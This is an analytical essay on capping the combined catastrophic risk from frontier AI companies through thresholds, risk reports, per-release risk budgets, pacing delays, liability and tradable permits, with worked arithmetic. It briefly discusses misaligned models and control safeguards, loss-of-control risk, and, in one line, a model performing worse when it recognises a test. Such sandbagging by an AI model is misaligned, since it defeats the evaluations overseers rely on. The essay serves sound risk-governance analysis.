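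Even if companies judge each increase in risk accurately, the total can still rise, because each company can accept a small increase. OpenAI's test is whether the increase is "meaningful" and Anthropic's earlier test was whether it was "small", but neither company gives a number for its term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover written commitments and may not reflect what the companies do. Still, without a stated maximum, outsiders have no figure to compare the accumulated risk with.

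According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when they decide how well to protect a model from theft. It is less clear whether the code lets them do this for safeguards against other dangers.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger thinks companies should never use marginal risk to justify dangerous work. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. Discovering another laboratory that is just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

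The arithmetic supports him in this example. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two together have a 21.4% chance, so the second adds about 10 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The companies' reasoning applies instead to cases where an attacker needs only one source of help and already has it.

Krueger's moral objection applies to both kinds. He doubts that "everyone else is doing it" excuses putting everybody's life at risk, and thinks the companies should cooperate to avoid building such systems. Courts sometimes take a similar view. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

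Krueger also points out that the number of companies multiplies the rate of increase. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. At that rate, the total would roughly triple in a year. Regulators could limit how fast each company adds risk, but he had seen nobody propose this.

One reader replied that people who work at Anthropic justify it by their belief that their work improves the odds of a good future, not by how little risk they add. Amodei makes the same argument. Krueger answered that he was criticising the role of marginal risk in policy, whatever reasons individuals had. Anthropic's July 2026 text supports him, since it includes a procedure for decisions that rest on marginal risk, although that procedure also requires the company to describe the benefits.

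Krueger accepted another reader's point that an extra developer adds little risk when each one is very likely to cause a catastrophe. He added that if a single project were that dangerous, nobody should want to start it. The companies would then be in a *stag hunt*, where each does best by cooperating as long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting whatever the others do.

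The distinction affects how useful Anthropic's conditional commitments are. In a stag hunt, a credible promise to be careful as long as everyone else is careful can be enough to keep everyone careful. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures has that form, but it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

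## Ways to cap the total risk from AI

Anyone who wants to cap the total risk from AI must first decide how much risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. The promise allowed them to define these thresholds by what a model can do, without estimating how likely it is to cause harm, and most did. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Crossing such a *capability threshold* triggers safeguards, but nobody has to estimate how much risk remains afterwards.

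### Thresholds for one model at a time

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a catastrophe could happen to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. Companies would mainly test for that capability, because tests are more reliable than risk estimates. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, but would not stop a release by itself.

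A risk limit has to be stricter when it covers fewer dangers. The US launch industry once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90 in a million. The period over which harm is counted matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit companies' yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

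AI companies mostly set a threshold for each danger separately. If a model has a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe through cyberattacks, 0.4% through biological weapons and 0.4% through loss of control, it stays under a 0.5% limit for each, although its total risk is about 1.2%. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' criteria for accepting several risks together are "often absent or left implicit". Other industries weight the risks and add them, or accept more of one risk in exchange for an equal or larger cut in another. This is harder with AI because stolen money, deaths and violations of rights have no obvious common unit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is safe in every other way.

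### What current laws count

Companies that follow the European code of practice for general-purpose AI assess risk one model at a time. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain in a report on each model why they went ahead with it. They must also include a safety margin in case tests miss a capability, a model improves after its assessment or a safeguard fails. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit it.

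California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to deal with catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for exceeding a limit shared by all developers. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its framework.

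In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Like the two state laws and the European code, it sets no limit on the combined risk from all the companies.

### Fixed baselines and regular reassessment

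A fixed baseline is the simplest improvement on these rules. Each company would count all the risk its models had added since a chosen date, however much the market had changed. Two companies already do this for biological weapons, but with different dates. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 for its "High" threshold, while Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its novel weapons threshold. A model could give a novice significant help compared with the 2021 tools but little compared with the 2023 models, so a regulator would have to choose one date for all companies.

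For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring how much risk AI adds. They want this stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a new danger, such as AI systems that escape human control, the baseline is zero, so the added risk equals the total risk.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against, because in a few years it may be difficult to find volunteers who learned none of their skills with the help of recent AI. Someone would still have to add up the companies' figures and set a limit.

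Another design requires a full reassessment once enough has changed since the last one. The company tracks the accumulated changes, so the rule catches those that are each too small to attract attention. This limits the total risk only if reviewers must also enforce a fixed cap. Suppose a company must reassess a model whenever its risk has grown by a quarter. If reviewers approve each rise because a quarter is modest, the risk after ten reassessments is 9.3 times its original level. If they may never approve more than twice the original risk, they will refuse the fourth rise.

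The company also needs to tell when the risk has grown by a quarter before it has done the assessment, so in practice it has to use a substitute, such as time or the amount of computing power. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that it could not make confident predictions about the buffer with its methods. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on periodic risk reports, with extra updates on individual models in between.

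### One account for a whole company

These reports come closer to a running total than any other design in use, because they cover all of a company's important models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes some unreleased models, which matter because a company's staff may run thousands of agents on them before release.

The report assesses misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, through a chain of claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company noticing. Another is that the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if one did.

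Claims like these are difficult to add up unless each phrase stands for a number. Suppose "somewhat likely" to be aligned means a 60% chance, and a misaligned model would certainly attempt something catastrophic. If "very unlikely" to succeed means 1%, the chance of catastrophe from this source is 0.4%. If it means 5%, the chance is 2%. Both readings are reasonable, but only the first fits within a total of 1%.

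Outside review is important because the company that creates the risk also keeps track of it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, METR, a research group that tests AI models, questioned the method used in a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, but GovAI notes that the company calls them "no hard commitments".

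Even a company that wanted a strict limit might not keep it while its competitors had none. One of the people who led Anthropic's rewrite of its responsible scaling policy wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the old version had made it easy to think the company was committing itself in advance ("binding ourselves to the mast") and would pause alone. This person had argued for changing the policy for about a year, and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

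### Dividing 1% among 200 releases

A limit for society as a whole would avoid this problem, because it would bind every developer. Nobody has adopted one, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a government decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years must not exceed 1%. If five developers each make four major releases a year, there will be 200 releases, and each may use

0.01 / (5 × 4 × 10) = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

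This allowance has to cover everything that follows from the release, including theft of the model and use inside the company. If the developer divides it equally among cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, each gets 1 in 60,000.

The government also has to define what counts as a catastrophe. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million. A limit that seems strict for the first event may be far too loose for the second, so the government would probably need separate limits.

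The allowance depends on how many releases there are and how closely their risks are linked.

| Assumptions for the ten years | Releases | Allowance per release |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, four releases a year, independent risks | 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ten developers | 400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Five developers, one release a month | 600 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Five developers, one possible shared flaw that would give each release a 1% risk | 200 | 1 in 8,700 |
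| The same, but the flaw would give each release a 10% risk | 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, but the flaw would make catastrophe certain | 200 | 1 in 100 |

If the risks are linked, the allowance for each release can be much larger, because many of the releases would be dangerous in the same circumstances. But a regulator who relied on this would be taking a serious gamble. If each release used an allowance of 1 in 100 and the risks turned out to be independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 87%. The allowance of 1 in 20,000 keeps the total within 1% however the risks are linked, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks.

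That guarantee holds only if the estimates are right, and estimates can also share a flaw. If every developer used the same method and it underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, the true total would be 9.5%.

New developers can also push the total past the limit. Suppose five more arrive after five years, when the first five have used half the limit. The remaining 0.5% must cover 200 more releases, so the allowance per release falls to 1 in 40,000. If the regulator left it at 1 in 20,000, the total would reach 1.5%. The regulator could hold back part of the limit for newcomers, as aviation regulators do for defects that nobody has found yet. Holding back a quarter would cut the initial allowance to about 1 in 27,000.

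Giving each release its own share also rewards developers for splitting releases, since a developer that turned four large releases into eight small ones would double its allowance. The regulator could prevent this by giving each developer a yearly share of 1 in 5,000 to divide among its releases. Developers would then argue about whether a company with a billion users should get the same share as one with a million.

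The total risk also depends on how long each model stays in use. If the 1 in 20,000 risk applied to each year of a model's use, and every model stayed available until the end of the decade, the 200 releases would add up to 1,100 years of use and about a 5.4% chance of a catastrophe. Models whose weights are public would keep adding risk after the decade ended.

Any such regulator would also need authority over foreign companies. Without it, a government could only limit the domestic share of the risk and guess how much of the total would come from foreign models.

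### What present tests can measure

By the rule of three, supporting the claim that a risk is below 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 trials without a catastrophe. Companies can't run that many trial releases, so they test whether a model could carry out steps towards a catastrophe.

One of the best public tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The paper also lists success rates below 5% for several earlier models that failed every time, but ten failures in a row rule out only rates above about 26%.

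Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so 60,000 attempts could use up to 6 trillion. The result would still describe success only in the simulation, and many more things have to happen before a release causes a catastrophe.

These tests can still trigger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen their protection as soon as a model's success rate in the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first success is a change that is hard to dispute. All developers must use the same number of attempts and the same token limit, because a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

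### Two ways to estimate the risk

Researchers have borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear engineers to get from test results to a probability of harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for it. Assessors list a system's capabilities, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then place each harm in a band for likelihood and another for severity, and the workbook combines the results into a report card.

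The bands are wide because evidence is scarce. If a band ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and all 200 releases in the example fell within it, the total risk would be between 0.2% and 2%. So even a correct estimate might not show whether the world was within its 1% limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues admit that the method suits AI less well than power stations. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a modern AI model. An AI system can also discover new ways to fail. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their bands are a reasonable response to this problem but do not solve it.

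Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm instead. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and subtract. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, or $10 million in total. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the damage becomes $30 million, so AI has added $20 million. The last factor is how widely available the model is. If restricted access cut criminals' use of the model to a tenth, the added harm would be $2 million.

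For cyberattacks, the paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). It concludes that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring this down to $1 billion, the figure the California law uses for a catastrophe, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

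The researchers call their figures illustrative. They chose the success rates, the number of attacks and the effect of each type of access themselves, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Their firmest conclusion is that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, and even this depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers.

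Expected harm is also a poor measure of catastrophe risk. The law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a year's total harm, almost three quarters of it from small crimes (phishing, fraud and common malware). A 6.8% yearly chance of a single $1 trillion disaster would have the same expected harm, but a society trying to avoid catastrophe should treat the two very differently.

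### Why the method failed for biology

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a usable threshold for biological weapons because there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks. Nobody has observed the success rate of a full attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. Researchers can check their guesses about cybercrime against records, since criminals attack computers every day.

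The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Estimates for the stages are hard to combine. An attacker who has several possible routes through a stage is more likely to complete it. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of success, so an analyst who considered only one would underestimate the risk almost threefold. Tests also concentrate on the stages that depend on information, where AI already helps a great deal, and they provide little evidence about the physical work.

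Anthropic has tested how much its models help people with biological tasks. By its measure, people were 1.82 times as successful with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as successful with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the level of 2 that Anthropic treats as a warning. Anthropic later judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the true figure for any of these models could be above or below 2. A model might also perform worse when it recognises a test.

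The failure shows which evidence is missing. Anterola and colleagues want independent experts to estimate how much AI helps at each physical stage and to state the range of uncertainty. Until those estimates exist, any share of the total limit assigned to biological risk would be a guess.

### Whether a budget gives false confidence

Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different dangers. A minister who is told that the total risk from AI is 0.6%, below a 1% limit, may feel reassured, although the true figure could be 6%.

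Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, since a high one could block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors each judge one step towards a catastrophe, so that none controls the final result. But if each of five assessors sets a probability 20% too low, the errors multiply, and the combined estimate is about a third of the correct one.

A budget can resist these pressures if it counts the chance that a risk analysis is wrong. Suppose a company is 95% sure that a release carries a risk of 1 in a million, but sees a 5% chance that its analysis is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, ten times the allowance in the example. To stay within the allowance, the company would have to be more than 99.5% sure of its analysis. Few developers could honestly claim that today, so a strictly enforced limit of this size would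 stop most major releases.

Some people would welcome that outcome, and others would see it as a reason to reject the limit. Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should collect data on near misses so that thresholds can play a larger part later.

Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds through safeguards, training and tests. He is right, and a risk budget would give them a reason to do so. But he has not said how low the odds should be. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is too vague for a regulator to enforce as a limit.

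### Limits on speed

A limit on speed restricts how fast AI advances, on the assumption that safety research needs time to catch up. It is easier to enforce than a limit on risk, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a probability. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Part 2, published on 30 November, proposed legislation.

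Under the proposal, companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Regulators could block a model too dangerous for its safeguards, and outside evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

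Anthropic has begun with shorter delays of its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company is trying a 14-day wait before a new model may do research on its successor's capabilities. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

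A compulsory wait between generations of AI models limits how many can be built in a year. If training and testing each generation takes 30 days and nothing else causes a delay, a 14-day wait allows about eight generations a year, a 60-day wait about four and a 90-day wait about three. But companies could keep using older models to build new ones during the wait, which would weaken the limit.

The wait also gives safety researchers time. At the rate of progress that *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, 14 days of safety research would cut the later hazard by 4%, six weeks by 11% and 90 days by 22%. These gains would add up over several generations, but only if the company used the time for safety work.

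Even if the yearly risk from AI grows slowly, the total becomes high if the growth continues. Suppose the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by the same amount each year. To keep the total over ten years to 1%, it could rise by at most 0.018 percentage points a year. At that pace, the total after twenty years would be almost 4%. A limit on how fast the risk rises therefore has to come with a point at which it stops rising.

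Regulators would also need to measure how fast AI is progressing. Anterola and colleagues propose a warning level for AI that speeds up AI research, which would be reached when scores on standard tests improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. At that pace, 15 months of ordinary progress would take place before the warning. A company that kept its progress at four times the trend would make four years of ordinary progress in one year without ever triggering it.

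Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race could produce the worst outcomes but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Legislation would partly answer this objection, depending on how independent the regulator was.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If the ban worked, it would prevent the steps they consider most dangerous, and no one would have to calculate a share of the total risk for those steps. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week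 delay would use up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead, so a country acting alone could repeat it only a few times.

### Liability, insurance and permits

Governments could also put a price on risk and let companies decide how to reduce it. Under liability law, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a release with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing it has an expected cost of $500 million. A company that had to pay for all the harm would spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

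No company could pay in full for a $10 trillion catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a $10 trillion catastrophe wiped out the company, its shareholders' losses would equal only 15% of the damage. Their expected loss from the release would be $75 million, so they would have too little reason to make it safer.

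Liability works better for smaller accidents that are warning signs of larger ones. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. Such lawsuits could make companies reveal how an accident happened, and the cost could persuade them to prevent the next one. But a claimant has to show that a particular model caused the harm, which is difficult if several models contributed.

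Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk before a release. Insurers would have a reason to inspect them and charge more for weak safeguards. However, an insurer that put the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000 would calculate a fair premium of anywhere from $50 million to $5 billion. Insurers also could not pay $10 trillion, so the government would have to cover most of the loss, and the premium would need to reflect the government's share.

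Neither liability nor insurance caps the total risk. If AI is profitable enough, companies will pay the damages or premiums and keep taking the risk. Tradable permits would cap the total and let the price vary. The regulator would issue permits adding up to a 1% risk over ten years, and each developer would need enough of them to cover the estimated risk of its releases.

Suppose one developer can halve the risk of a release, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, for $50 million, while a competitor would have to spend $400 million on the same reduction. The first developer could make the cut and sell its spare permits to the competitor for $200 million. Both would gain, and the total risk would be the same as if the competitor had made the cut itself, but the reduction would cost $350 million less.

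This works for pollutants that a meter can measure. With AI, the first developer would be selling an estimated reduction. If its safeguards did not work, its risk would still be 1 in 20,000, the competitor would have used the permits, and the total would exceed the limit even though both companies held enough permits on paper. Companies could also make money from each reduction they claimed, so permits would create more pressure to underestimate risk than an ordinary limit would.
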